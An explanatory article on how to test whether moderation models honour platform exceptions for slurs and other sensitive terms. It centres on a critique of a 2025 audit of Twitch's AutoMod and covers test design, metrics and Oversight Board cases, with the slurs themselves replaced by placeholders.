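# Testing whether moderation models respect platform exceptions for sensitive terms, using examples generated by language models

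## What platform exceptions are and how they can be tested

Social media platforms commonly forbid slurs, the words people use to demean others for their race, religion, sexuality or another such trait. They allow slurs in stated circumstances, such as when members of the targeted group use the word about themselves or when someone describes having been insulted. A clause that allows otherwise forbidden content is a platform exception. Platforms increasingly moderate with software, so a written exception does little for users unless the software applies it. Outside researchers can test whether it does by submitting texts that the exception covers and recording which ones the software flags.

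Take one slur in three short posts:

- "Nobody wants you here, you [slur]."
- "Ten years out and still the proudest [slur] in this town."
- "I was once called a [slur] at work by a colleague."

The post about the colleague comes from the *Community Guidelines* of the live-streaming site Twitch, which give it as an example of denouncing slurs, which the rules permit. A word filter blocks any post that contains a word on its list of forbidden words. The insult, the boast and the complaint all contain the same word, so the filter can't separate them. It blocks all three if the word is on the list and lets all three through if someone removes it.

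A sensitive term is a word or phrase that often appears in violating posts but also has permitted uses. Slurs are one kind, and the names of minority groups can be sensitive terms too. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports a talk by a Sony PlayStation engineer about software that scored friendly mentions of protected groups as likely discrimination. Sony had trained it on previously moderated content, in which those groups often appeared in discriminatory posts. Software can therefore behave rather like a word filter even if it has no word list.

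### Moderation models and their errors

A moderation model is an automated system that decides whether a text breaks a rule. Many such models output a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, outputs the probability that a text violates a policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma and 0.7 for Perspective API, an older scoring service that is now being retired. ShieldGemma is also a policy-prompted model, which means it receives the written policy as part of its input, whereas older models learned their standard from labelled training posts.

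Adjusting the threshold helps only where the model already scores violating posts higher than permitted ones. Suppose the insult above scores 0.93, the boast 0.78 and the complaint 0.64. A threshold of 0.5 flags all three posts, 0.7 flags the insult and the boast, and 0.85 correctly flags only the insult. If the boast had scored 0.95 instead, any threshold low enough to flag the insult would also flag the boast.

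The model can err by flagging a permitted post (a false positive) or by passing a violating one (a false negative). Two rates describe its behaviour on a set of test texts:

- wrongful-flag rate = permitted examples flagged ÷ all permitted examples
- detection rate = violating examples flagged ÷ all violating examples

Raising the threshold can lower the rates of wrongful flags and detected attacks, but it can't increase either. An operator who wants fewer wrongful flags from the same model will usually miss more attacks.

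### The main kinds of exception

In reclaimed use, members of the group a slur targets use it to express pride or closeness. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, allows slurs "used self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the speaker's intention is clear. Twitch has a similar clause that also covers terms of endearment. Affectionate use is harder for a model to classify because the speaker applies the word to somebody else, and "love you, you old [slur]" looks much like an insult.

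The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation, describes real examples in its decision *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). An Ecuadorian user had greeted a friend with a word historically used to demean indigenous and mestizo people. A Turkish speaker walking through Berlin had used a slur for gay men to describe themselves. Meta removed these posts and three others, then restored all five after the Board raised them. The decision does not specify whether software or human reviewers removed the posts, so the cases illustrate the exceptions but do not measure any model's performance.

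People also repeat slurs and hateful statements to condemn or report them, and Meta, Twitch and YouTube all allow this to some extent. YouTube says that a video quoting a call for racial violence is more likely to stay up if it criticises the speaker. For hate speech, the criticism has to appear in the video or audio itself, and a disclaimer in the description is not enough.

Platforms also make exceptions for educational content. Under YouTube's *Hate speech policy*, a documentary may explain how theories of racial inferiority changed over time, but may not claim that scientific evidence supports such a theory today. One of the five posts that Meta restored was a Hindi history lesson about a 19th-century revolutionary. The video repeatedly used a caste slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed.

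Some exceptions cover art and music. Twitch allows slurs in songs, and singing along to them, as long as the song is not hateful and the slurs do not come with other denigrating content. Meta exempts satire only if the post mocks or criticises the violating elements, or attributes them to someone else in order to do so. The kinds of exception can overlap. Another of the restored posts showed a rap battle, and its author defended it to the Board as art, but Meta restored it on the ground that the rappers had used the slurs self-referentially.

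Exceptions can be narrower than a common-sense notion of harmless speech. Twitch bans one racial slur whatever the speaker's purpose. Meta explained in *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) that reviewers lean towards treating a listed slur as a violation when they lack context and see no other permitted use. A friendly but vague post may therefore fall outside the exception.

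### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it to talk about the word itself. In the three posts above, the insult uses the slur and the complaint about the colleague mentions it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied the distinction between use and mention in counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose harmful posts. Across 1,826 pairs of a hateful or misinforming statement and a reply to it, the longest run of text that the two shared averaged 3.44 words. Replies tend to repeat the phrase they reject, and online writers often leave out the quotation marks that would set it apart. The best language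 model in the study, GPT-4, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. According to Bernard, Gligorić told a conference in the autumn of 2025 that language models, including the newest commercial ones at the time, still failed to tell counterspeech from the speech it opposed in at least 15–20% of cases, though prompting the models to reason step by step cut the errors substantially.

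A platform's rules determine which posts are permitted, and they do not always permit mentions of a slur or forbid uses of it. The proud boast *uses* the slur, and many platforms permit it. Mentions can also do harm. Twitch's *Slurs Education Resource* cites the philosopher Kent Bach's observation that even mentioning a slur brings its history to mind. A model that perfectly separated use from mention, and flagged only uses, would still flag reclaimed uses that a platform permits and pass mentions that it forbids.

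### Why ordinary test sets say little about exceptions

Researchers usually evaluate moderation models on datasets of posts that people have labelled as hateful or not. Permitted uses of slurs are rare in such data. Reclaimed uses are a minority even in MultiPRIDE, a 2026 research competition whose organisers collected tweets with LGBTQ+ terms to study reclamation. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, count 207 reclaimed uses among 1,086 Italian tweets (19%) and 133 among 876 Spanish ones (15%). *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes the same imbalance in data that also include English. The share of permitted uses of all kinds is probably higher, because the remaining tweets include every use that is not reclaimed, not only attacks. When permitted uses are rare, a model can get all of them wrong and still have high overall accuracy. If 30 posts in a test set of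 1,000 are permitted uses of slurs, a model that wrongly flags all 30 and classifies the rest correctly is 97% accurate.

The labels are a deeper problem because they follow the dataset's definition of hate, not any platform's rules. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) compared the definitions behind four widely used datasets. One definition excludes posts that report or reject hate from what counts as hateful. Another, a related definition they had to use as a stand-in, treats in-group use and quoted lyrics as not hateful. HateCheck's definition counts reclaimed slurs and counterspeech as non-hateful, and the fourth does not address the speaker's stance. They point out that a model's agreement with a dataset's labels does not show that it follows a definition.

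Surveys suggest that this is normal. Of the 135 hate speech datasets covered by *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 23 report no definition and 71 borrow an earlier one. In *HatePRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) judged that only 8% of the dataset papers they examined align with the rules of the platform the data came from. This mismatch can lower a model's score for a correct decision. If an affectionate message had contained the slur that Twitch never allows, an annotator might well have labelled the message harmless, and a model that correctly enforced Twitch's rule would then have been marked wrong.

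### The basic test

A tester can instead start from the rule, by picking a platform exception and some sensitive terms and then writing two groups of texts with those terms. Permitted examples, which some studies call policy-adherence examples, use a term in a way the policy allows. Violating controls use the same term in a way the policy forbids. The proud boast at the start would be a permitted example, and the insult would be a violating control.

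People then check every text for label validity, that is, whether the policy in question actually permits or prohibits it as labeled. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities judge reclaimed language, found no consensus within the communities and concluded that annotation by group members alone does not yield reliable labels. The tester then submits the permitted and violating texts to the moderation model under identical settings and compares the flag rates.

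The permitted examples and the violating controls contain the same terms, so the presence of those terms cannot explain a difference in flag rates. A model that respects the exception must flag the controls more often than the permitted examples. The table shows five imaginary models, each tested on 100 permitted examples and 100 violating controls.

| Behaviour of the model | Wrongful-flag rate | Detection rate | Difference (percentage points) |
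|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Separates the groups perfectly | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Strict, with partial separation | 40% | 90% | 50 |
| Lenient, with partial separation | 5% | 55% | 50 |

A model that flags everything gets a perfect score on the violating controls, and one that flags nothing gets a perfect score on the permitted examples, though neither separates the two groups. A word filter with the tested slurs on its list would get the same result as the model in the top row, since every text in the test contains one of those slurs. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a test set for Facebook's hate speech rules, added non-hateful examples because a model can do well on hateful ones simply by having a low threshold. The bottom two rows show why a tester should report both rates and not only the difference. The strict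 model flags eight times as many permitted posts as the lenient one, while the lenient model misses 45 attacks and the strict one misses ten.

### Why a language model writes the examples

The examples don't have to be machine-written, but a test needs many of them. Testing ten terms against four kinds of exception, with five examples of each combination, takes 200 permitted examples and another 200 controls. Collecting real posts is slow, and for some rules few can be found. When Zheng and colleagues searched existing datasets for posts matching each of Facebook's 41 hate speech guidelines of November 2022, they found only three for the guideline on services that claim to change a person's sexual orientation. They filled such gaps partly with text from the language model GPT-3, and 1,385 of their 7,704 examples were machine-written. Chance and Chang used a corpus of 300 human-written posts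 on three slurs, with each post judged by at least five community members.

The language model that writes the test examples is the generator. It can produce hundreds of drafts in minutes, at a small fraction of what human writers would cost, and the tester can ask it to vary the speaker, tone and situation so that the examples are not all the same sentence with a different slur. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the permitted examples for their audit of AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool. Sony used generated text for training rather than testing, to give its models a more diverse and balanced mix of friendly and hostile mentions of particular groups. A generator saves time and money only on the writing, because someone still has to read every draft and check its label against the policy.

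## A complete example: the 2025 audit of Twitch's AutoMod

In the winter of 2024–25, Shukla and colleagues audited AutoMod, the tool that Twitch gives streamers for filtering their chat. They mainly measured how well AutoMod catches hate, but they also used sentences written by GPT-4o to test whether it lets through the uses of sensitive terms that Twitch's rules allow. AutoMod flagged nearly all of these sentences. The result is less clear than it first appears, because most of the sentences they published would be allowed on Twitch even without an exception.

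AutoMod holds each message it flags until a moderator allows or denies it, according to Twitch's developer documentation. Streamers set the strictness of each filter from 0 (no filtering) to 4 (maximum). The researchers switched on the four filters that deal with discrimination: disability; misogyny; race, ethnicity or religion; and sexuality, sex or gender. They kept these four at level 4, except where they note otherwise, and left the separate profanity filter off.

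### Closed channels and three bots

The researchers needed a platform where they could adjust the moderation and post hateful texts without anyone else seeing them. They surveyed 43 large platforms and compared Reddit, Discord and Twitch in detail. They chose Twitch because its filters are unusually configurable and AutoMod attaches a reason to each decision. A Twitch stream without tags is also private in practice, so the team could post to its own channels without an audience.

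Each run used three bots, which are chat accounts controlled by a program. A messenger bot posted the texts, sending fewer than 20 every 30 seconds to stay within Twitch's limits. A receiver bot recorded every message that was visible to viewers. The third bot subscribed to a Twitch event feed that reported each message AutoMod held, along with the category and the fragment of text that triggered the decision. Twitch also lets developers check directly whether AutoMod would hold a given text, but this check returns only a yes or a no.

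From December 2024 to January 2025, the team recorded decisions on around 300,000 messages. The messages came from a collection of just over 107,000 comments, parts of which the team sent again under other filter settings. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team had to register about 30 accounts to finish.

Some messages reached neither the chat nor the event feed. The researchers posted a few of them by hand and found that Twitch was blocking them before they reached AutoMod. Most contained specific slurs, with two spellings of one racial slur appearing nearly 800 times. The audit counts these messages as caught, so its detection rates describe all of Twitch's chat filtering, not just AutoMod. In a test of reclaimed slurs on Twitch, a permitted example that contains one of these slurs may therefore never reach AutoMod.

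### Overall results

The comments came from four research datasets. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains social media posts that annotators rated for offensiveness. The Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets that express hatred without open slurs. DynaHate contains texts that trained annotators wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. ToxiGen contains hostile and harmless statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups.

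At maximum filtering, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful texts and passed 84% of the benign ones. In the table, the second figure appears as 16%, the share of benign texts that AutoMod flagged.

| Dataset | Hateful texts flagged | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and benign texts equally often, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. The researchers used the language model Llama 3.3 to look for swear words in the benign DynaHate texts that AutoMod had flagged, and it found them in nearly 73%. It found none in about 90% of the hateful texts that AutoMod had missed across three of the datasets. Both results are consistent with AutoMod reacting more to swear words than to how they are used.

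The 84% is a rough figure. The researchers counted an SBIC post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, and all the rest as benign. A post that most but not all annotators found offensive therefore counted as benign, and AutoMod may have been right to flag some of those. No one selected the benign texts for sensitive terms, either, so the figure doesn't measure how AutoMod treats permitted uses of such terms. The researchers ran two further tests that address this more directly.

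### Replacing group names with slurs

The researchers took 110 hateful SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed and read each one to confirm that it was offensive but contained no slur. A program then replaced the name of the group in each post with a slur for that group. AutoMod caught all 110 altered posts.

These are counterfactual pairs, because the two texts in each pair differ only in the term. A simple program swapped the terms without a language model, as the published examples show. One has a plural noun where the sentence needs an adjective. Such errors probably did no harm here, since the aim was to change only the term.

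Chance can't explain the jump from zero to 110 either, because AutoMod would have missed the 110 originals again if they had been resent. In a separate check, Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful posts and AutoMod blocked 35. When they resent those posts mixed with 100 benign ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35. Changing the order of the messages didn't change any decision.

So adding a slur is enough to get these posts flagged. The test does not show whether AutoMod honours an exception, because both versions of every post break Twitch's rules. Twitch prohibits content that perpetuates negative stereotypes about a protected group, with or without a slur. AutoMod was therefore wrong to allow the original posts and right to flag the altered ones.

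A plain word filter would also have caught all 110 altered posts. The researchers would have needed to test permitted sentences with the same slurs to find out whether AutoMod does more than match words. They do not report how many of the 110 posts Twitch's earlier filter stopped before AutoMod could act, so that filter may account for part of the sensitivity to slurs.

### The policy-adherence test

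For the test of permitted uses, the researchers picked 20 fragments from SBIC by hand. They describe these as sensitive but not slurs. They then pasted a prompt into the ChatGPT website that quoted Twitch's exception and asked GPT-4o for ten examples with each fragment "in positive or neutral contexts". According to the prompt, each example should use the phrase:

- in an empowering or endearing way
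- in educational contexts, to raise awareness
- in neutral or harmless contexts that fit Twitch's policy

AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the resulting sentences at level 2, which Twitch calls "some filtering", and 98.5% at level 4. The researchers give only percentages, but with ten examples for each of 20 fragments, the counts would be 179 and 197 of 200 sentences.

The abstract of Shukla and colleagues' paper reports that AutoMod blocks "up to 89.5%" of such examples, but the maximum in the paper is 98.5%. The abstract's two headline results also aren't directly comparable, because the low detection rates come from level 4 and the 89.5% comes from level 2. For the 22% detection rate, the comparable level 4 figure is 98.5%.

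### Whether the examples needed an exception

The paper prints four of the sentences. One reads "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". Another tells somebody that they are loved and part of the family, gay or not. A third calls ISIS a terrorist organisation and says people should learn about the danger it poses. No Twitch rule forbids any of them. Twitch bans terrorist propaganda, for instance, but a warning about a terrorist group is not propaganda.

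In the remaining sentence, the speakers proudly call themselves by a common insult for women. Only this sentence of the four plausibly depends on the exception. Twitch's *Hateful Conduct Education Resource* defines a slur broadly, as an offensive or degrading term that people often use to attack someone over a protected characteristic, so the insult could qualify. Nobody outside Twitch can check whether it does, because Twitch keeps its list of prohibited slurs secret.

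Few of the examples need the exception because the researchers chose fragments that were not slurs. Twitch's Community Guidelines place the exception directly after the ban on hateful slurs and limit it to "certain words or terms" that might otherwise break the rules. Twitch's *Introducing Our New Hateful Conduct & Harassment Policy* (2020) justifies the exception on the grounds that some slurs have a history of reclamation, or of casual use that signals belonging to a group.

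Twitch restricts some ordinary words, but only when people use them against someone. In the same 2020 post, Twitch explained that it prohibits "virgin" and "incel" as negative comments on another person's sexual practices, and that using the words on their own would not lead to a penalty. A friendly sentence containing "virgin" falls outside this prohibition, so it is a useful test of whether a model over-applies the rule, but it doesn't test whether the model respects an exception.

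The prompt widened the gap. It gave GPT-4o the exception without the ban on slurs that it modifies. Of the uses the prompt requested, only the empowering or endearing ones match the quoted text. Twitch allows educational discussion of hateful content in another part of its guidelines, which the prompt left out, and the request for neutral or harmless uses matches no exception. The prompt also quoted Twitch's allowance for slurs in songs but did not ask for a song. The paper does not break down the results by kind of use, so readers cannot tell how AutoMod treated the empowering sentences.

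They also report no human check of the sentences, though they did read all 110 posts in the slur-swapping test. A few bad examples would hardly change the result. If 20 of the 200 sentences broke Twitch's rules and AutoMod rightly flagged them all, it would still have flagged 159 of the other 180 (88%) at level 2. A check would have been more useful for separating the sentences that rely on the exception from those that no rule covers.

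The level 4 result supports a conclusion even without that sorting. Suppose 50 of the 200 sentences relied on the exception. Only three sentences got through at level 4, so AutoMod must have flagged at least 47 of those 50. But 21 got through at level 2, and if they all relied on the exception, AutoMod flagged only 29 of those 50, or 58%. The abstract's 89.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AutoMod ignored the exception at level 2.

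### Missing controls and hand-picked fragments

The researchers report no violating controls built around the same 20 fragments. This would normally be a serious gap, but it matters less here because AutoMod flagged almost all the harmless sentences. Even if it had flagged every violating control, it would have flagged attacks only 1.5 percentage points more often than harmless sentences at level 4, and 10.5 points more often at level 2. AutoMod therefore barely took the rest of the sentence into account when these fragments appeared.

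The audit's own data suggest caution in extending this result beyond the 20 fragments. ToxiGen's benign half also consists of harmless, machine-written statements about minority groups, and AutoMod at level 4 flagged 2% of the roughly 20,000 that the researchers sent it. They had kept only statements that a classifier rated as clearly non-toxic, which made the sample easy, but "All LGBTQ people should live freely" is easy too. Mentioning a minority group can't by itself explain a rate of 98.5%, so the particular fragments must have made most of the difference.

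The researchers do not explain how they chose the 20 fragments in the adherence test. The event feed shows which fragment triggered each decision, so anyone who picks fragments after reading it will tend to pick triggers, perhaps without meaning to. In another test, on spelling tricks, the researchers picked 50 sensitive fragments from SBIC by hand and had GPT-4o write sentences with each one, first unaltered and then disguised. AutoMod flagged every sentence with an unaltered fragment, although the prompt had asked only for meaningful sentences, not for hateful ones. If the researchers chose the 20 fragments in a similar way, that choice alone made a very high flag rate likely.

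It would have been better to list the sensitive terms in SBIC, draw 20 at random and report the results for each. The 89.5% and 98.5% apply only to the 20 fragments tested, which may not be typical. They don't measure how often AutoMod holds back harmless uses of sensitive terms in real chats. They are also less precise than figures from 200 independent examples would be, because there are ten sentences per fragment.

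The findings that hold up are narrower than the abstract suggests, but they still reflect badly on AutoMod. Some words trigger it almost regardless of what the speaker is saying. In the paper's opening illustration, AutoMod holds the message "All LGBTQ people should live freely" under the filter for sexuality, sex or gender, but lets through a message in the same chat calling for trans students to be put in a separate class so that they would "not gross me out". Both decisions are wrong, whether or not the platform makes exceptions for sensitive terms. It is less clear whether they also put Twitch in breach of its own policy, since AutoMod only holds messages for review and streamers choose its settings.

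The test barely covers reclaimed slurs. The researchers say the adherence sentences contain no slurs, and the altered posts in the other test contain slurs but no permitted uses. The audit therefore includes no test of a recognised slur used in a way that Twitch allows. Given how AutoMod responded to both sets, it is reasonable to guess that it flags reclaimed slurs too.

### The comparison with language models

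Shukla and colleagues also compared AutoMod with seven openly available language models, among them versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1. They used these as policy-prompted models, giving each one the relevant parts of Twitch's guidelines, including the exception for empowering and endearing uses, and asking whether a comment complied. The test set was a random sample of 10,000 texts, half hateful and half benign. The language models detected between 72% and 86% of the hateful texts, while AutoMod detected 24%.

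The comparison can't show whether a model that can read the exception will apply it, because the researchers did not report running the language models on the 200 adherence sentences. The 10,000 texts came from general hate speech data, which contain few permitted uses of slurs.

The researchers' figures do allow a rough estimate of how many benign texts each model flagged. They report an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are hateful. When a test set is half hateful and half benign, the two numbers determine the rest:

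share of benign texts flagged = (2 × detection rate ÷ F1) − detection rate − 1

AutoMod's detection rate of 0.24 and F1 of 0.34 imply that it flagged about 17% of the benign texts. The same calculation gives roughly 19% to 37% for the language models, though the lowest of these rates may be no different from AutoMod's because the published scores have only two decimals. The language models were much better at telling hateful texts from benign ones. The best of them flagged hateful texts at a rate nearly 60 percentage points higher than benign texts, compared with about 7 points for AutoMod. This advantage came from catching more hate, as none of the models clearly flagged fewer benign texts than AutoMod did.

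Six of the seven models date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Running the adherence sentences through the models would have taken little effort and allowed a direct comparison with AutoMod. Even a perfect result would have needed careful interpretation, because a model that recognises "All LGBTQ people should live freely" as harmless may still flag a reclaimed slur.

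## Turning a written exception into testable conditions

The AutoMod audit gave GPT-4o a whole exception as one block of text, and most of the published sentences did not need the exception. A tester can avoid this by splitting the exception into conditions before anyone writes an example. Each condition then needs a text that meets it, one that fails it and one on which reasonable readers could disagree.

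### The conditions in Twitch's clause

Twitch bans hateful slurs, "either untargeted or directed towards another individual", and then lets people use certain terms "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment when such intent is clear". A message with a slur in it qualifies only if:

- the slur is one of the terms that Twitch allows
- the speaker uses it in an empowering or affectionate way
- the speaker's intent is clear

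The separate exception for music has two conditions of its own: a song that isn't hateful and no other denigrating content.

The tester should first check whether a text would break the rules if the exception did not exist, because a text that would be allowed anyway can't test the exception. YouTube reviews videos in the same order, looking first for a violation and then for context that justifies an exception.

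The table gives invented examples for Twitch. Each control should fail on the condition in its row.

| Condition | Permitted example | Violating control | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed term | "Proud [slur], happily married to another one." | The same sentence with the racial slur that Twitch never allows | The same sentence with a slur that has little history of reclamation |
| Empowering use | "We took the word [slur] back, and now it's on our banner." | "Look at those [slur]s with their banner. They don't belong on Twitch." | "Late again, useless [slur] that I am." |
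| Affectionate use | "Happy birthday to my favourite [slur], I love you." | "Nobody came to your birthday, you [slur]." | "You absolute [slur], never change." |
| Clear intent | "I'm a lesbian and I call myself a [slur] with pride." | The slur on its own, posted over and over | "Big [slur] energy in here tonight." |
| Music | A streamer sings along: "Me and my [slur]s run this town." | A streamer sings along: "[slur]s ruin every town." | A viewer types the permitted lyric in the chat |

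The condition in the first row concerns the word, so the control changes that word and keeps the rest of the sentence the same. Twitch's list of slurs is secret, so the safest choice for permitted examples is a slur with a long public record of reclamation.

The joke about being late is borderline because Twitch says only that self-deprecating terms in a positive or joking tone "may be treated differently" from terms aimed at someone else. Read strictly, the policy forbids the ambiguous messages in the third and fourth rows, because the ban on slurs applies again whenever the intent is unclear. But careful readers can disagree about whether "never change" makes the affection clear enough, and Twitch publishes no test for that.

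Borderline cases need a separate score. Suppose a model flags 10 of 100 permitted examples and 30 of 40 borderline ones. Its wrongful-flag rate is 10%, but it would rise to 29% if the tester counted the borderline texts as permitted. The 75% flag rate on borderline texts is still worth reporting because it shows how strict the model is when the policy is unclear.

### What a single line of text can settle

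Some conditions depend only on the words of the message, so a one-line test works well. Twitch gives "I was at the supermarket and heard someone yell [slur]" as an example of permitted denunciation, and no fact about the speaker would change that label. A useful control keeps the report but adds approval: "I heard someone yell [slur] at the supermarket, and he was right." A model that allows every quoted slur will fail to flag this message.

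Whether a slur counts as reclaimed can depend on who is speaking, and Twitch's documents differ on whether to take this into account. According to its current enforcement notes, Twitch considers, among other things, whether the reported user belongs to the targeted group. In its 2020 announcement, Twitch wrote that it should not be in a position to determine anyone's identity, and that slurs remain forbidden when people use them in an explicitly hateful or targeted way. "Proud [slur]" from someone outside the group who clearly means it well is therefore acceptable under the 2020 announcement but might not be under the current notes.

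A one-line test can state the speaker's identity in the text, though it can't establish who wrote the message. Comparing "I'm a lesbian and a proud [slur]" with "Proud [slur] here" shows whether a stated identity affects the model's decision. It doesn't show whether the model treats actual group members correctly, because many of them never state their identity. The test also needs an abusive control, such as "I'm gay, so I can say it: you're a worthless [slur]." Without one, a model that allows every message containing an identity claim would get a perfect score.

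Self-reference is easier to identify in a text than group membership. The drag performer in Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) called themselves a "[slur] martyr" in a caption. Meta removed the post and later restored it as a self-referential use. According to the Oversight Board, Meta pointed to first-person phrases such as "one of my [slur]s" when it restored the rap battle described earlier. A tester can include such phrases in the permitted examples.

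Other conditions depend on the setting. A lyric may look like an attack to someone who doesn't recognise the song. Twitch's music exception mentions singing along but not typing lyrics, and AutoMod filters only chat, so even a well-made AutoMod test of this exception would consist of borderline cases. A channel's habits matter too. To judge whether harsh banter is harassment, Twitch looks at whether the target or their moderators have issued time-outs, bans or reports. Similarly, "You absolute [slur]" may be affectionate between old friends, but a single chat message doesn't show their history.

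The tester can describe the setting in the text, or supply the earlier messages if the model accepts them. If neither is possible, the result only shows how the model treats a line without context, so it can't establish that the model broke the policy.

Meta has had human reviewers judge part of a post without seeing the rest. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a poem that an Instagram user posted across eight images in January 2025. Meta's automated systems flagged the second image, which contained two slurs, and sent it to a moderator who couldn't see the other seven. The moderator removed it, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. The Board found it "virtually impossible" to recognise the permitted use from that image alone. A tester who cuts a line out of a longer permitted post should therefore label the line again, because the exception may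 no longer apply to it.

### A word that is allowed until someone misuses it

Twitch's rule on "Zionist" has the opposite default. The word is allowed unless the speaker uses it as a stand-in for Jews or Israelis to promote harm, make dehumanising comparisons or spread antisemitic stereotypes. Twitch allows "Zionist settlers keep encroaching Palestinian borders" and prohibits "Zionist" followed by the name of an animal. Users may criticise Zionism as a political movement but may not call for violence against it.

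These cases can usually be decided from the text, so the rule suits one-line tests well. Twitch's two examples differ in several ways, though, so a tester would do better to keep "Zionist settlers" as the subject of both sentences and change only what follows.

"I can't stand Zionists" is a good borderline case. It contains no threat, animal comparison or obvious stereotype, but Twitch also forbids statements that dismiss an entire protected group. Its announcement of the rule, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Twitch forbids the use of 'Zionist' to 'attack or demean'*, covered uses that "attack or demean" people for their background or religious belief. Whether the example breaks the rule depends on whether "Zionists" means supporters of a movement or Jews in general, which is unclear from the sentence alone.

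The tester should report these results separately from results on slurs. As with "virgin", a wrongful flag here means the model has applied a prohibition too widely rather than ignored an exception.

### How the wording differs between platforms

Several platforms may permit the same sentence for different reasons. The table compares the current rules of Twitch, Meta and YouTube with those in Discord's *Hateful Conduct Policy Explainer*.

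| Platform | Reclaimed or affectionate use | Condemning or reporting | Education, art and satire | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | Empowering use and endearment | Denouncing slurs in context | Music; satire and education if the context is clear | "We allow" |
| Meta | Self-referential or empowering use | Condemning or reporting on speech | Satire that mocks or criticises the violating elements | "We allow", if the intention is clear |
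| YouTube | No specific clause | Condemnation can count as context | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context | "We may make exceptions" |
| Discord | "Reclaimed language" | No specific clause | Obvious satire; educational or documentary purposes | "We may grant exceptions" |

YouTube has no clause on reclaimed slurs, but it may not need one, because it forbids slurs that "incite or promote hatred" and a proud self-description does neither. The tester can use the same sentence for both YouTube and Twitch, but if a model flags it, the tester has to describe the failure as a misapplied ban on YouTube and as a missed exception on Twitch.

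The verbs in the last column affect how strongly a flag indicates a breach of the policy. In an earlier version of its page, Discord promised that it "will give exceptions" for reclaimed language, so a flag on a clearly reclaimed use would have contradicted the policy. The current wording, "may grant", leaves Discord some discretion, which makes the same flag weaker evidence of a breach. Meta also reserves discretion for unclear cases, where it "may remove" a post, so an ambiguous message is neither plainly permitted nor plainly forbidden on Facebook.

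Exceptions are also easy to overlook when policies are long or scattered. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports the length of four platforms' moderation policies: 3,014 words for Bluesky, 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta. These totals cover every kind of forbidden content, and about 21,000 of Meta's words are detailed enforcement rules. Twitch spreads its policy on slurs alone across the rule itself, the enforcement notes, an FAQ and the 2020 announcement. A tester who copies only the main clause will miss the permission to denounce slurs and the absolute ban on one of them.

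The tester should also save a dated copy of the policy. Naidu (2025) reported in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* that YouTube had expanded its wording on exceptions in several policies, including its hate speech policy. A test set from before the change may contain labels that the new wording doesn't support.

### Reasoned labels from the Oversight Board

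Platforms rarely explain why they allow a particular post. Meta's Oversight Board gives reasons for its decisions, which can help a tester write and label examples for Meta's rules.

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns a November 2021 post by an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arab culture. The post contained pictures of words used to insult effeminate men. In the caption, the user wrote that they did not "condone or encourage" the use of these words, that they had been abused with one of the slurs, and that they wanted to reclaim its power.

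Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. Three decided that it broke the hate speech rules. One restored it after an appeal, and another, handling a report of nudity or sexual activity, took no action. Meta couldn't explain the errors because its moderators don't record their reasons. It restored the post permanently only after an employee happened to flag it for internal review. A tester who used the final moderator's decision as the correct label would have put the post among the violating controls.

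The Board found that two exceptions applied, one for self-referential or empowering use and one for quoting hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness. Meta relied on the exception for condemning and discussing slurs. Because the Board and Meta agreed on the label but differed partly on the reason, a tester who sorts examples by exception should allow one example to fall under several.

A tester can also use the reasons to build a short permitted example, such as "People shouted [slur] at me for the way I walk. Nobody should use it as an insult, and I'm taking it back." The tester can then remove the rejection of the insult, or the personal history, and see when the model starts to flag the text. Each shortened version needs a new label, because the Oversight Board held that an explicit statement of intent is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for an exception to apply.

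Meta has applied a narrower standard. In the Argentine case, it told the Oversight Board that moderators don't have to infer a user's intent but can consider it if the post makes it obvious, as in "I denounce the use of [slur]." The Board objected that people express condemnation in far less formulaic ways. A test can therefore safely label a formulaic denunciation as permitted, but an ironic or poetic one is permitted under the Board's reading and doubtful under the one Meta gives its reviewers. A test made up only of formulaic sentences would be easy to label but would leave out the posts that Meta is most likely to get wrong.

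The slur list can also change. After the Board chose the Arabic case, Meta reviewed one of the slurs and removed it from its general Arabic list but kept it on its Maghreb list. The same sentence could then contain a listed slur in one market but not in another.

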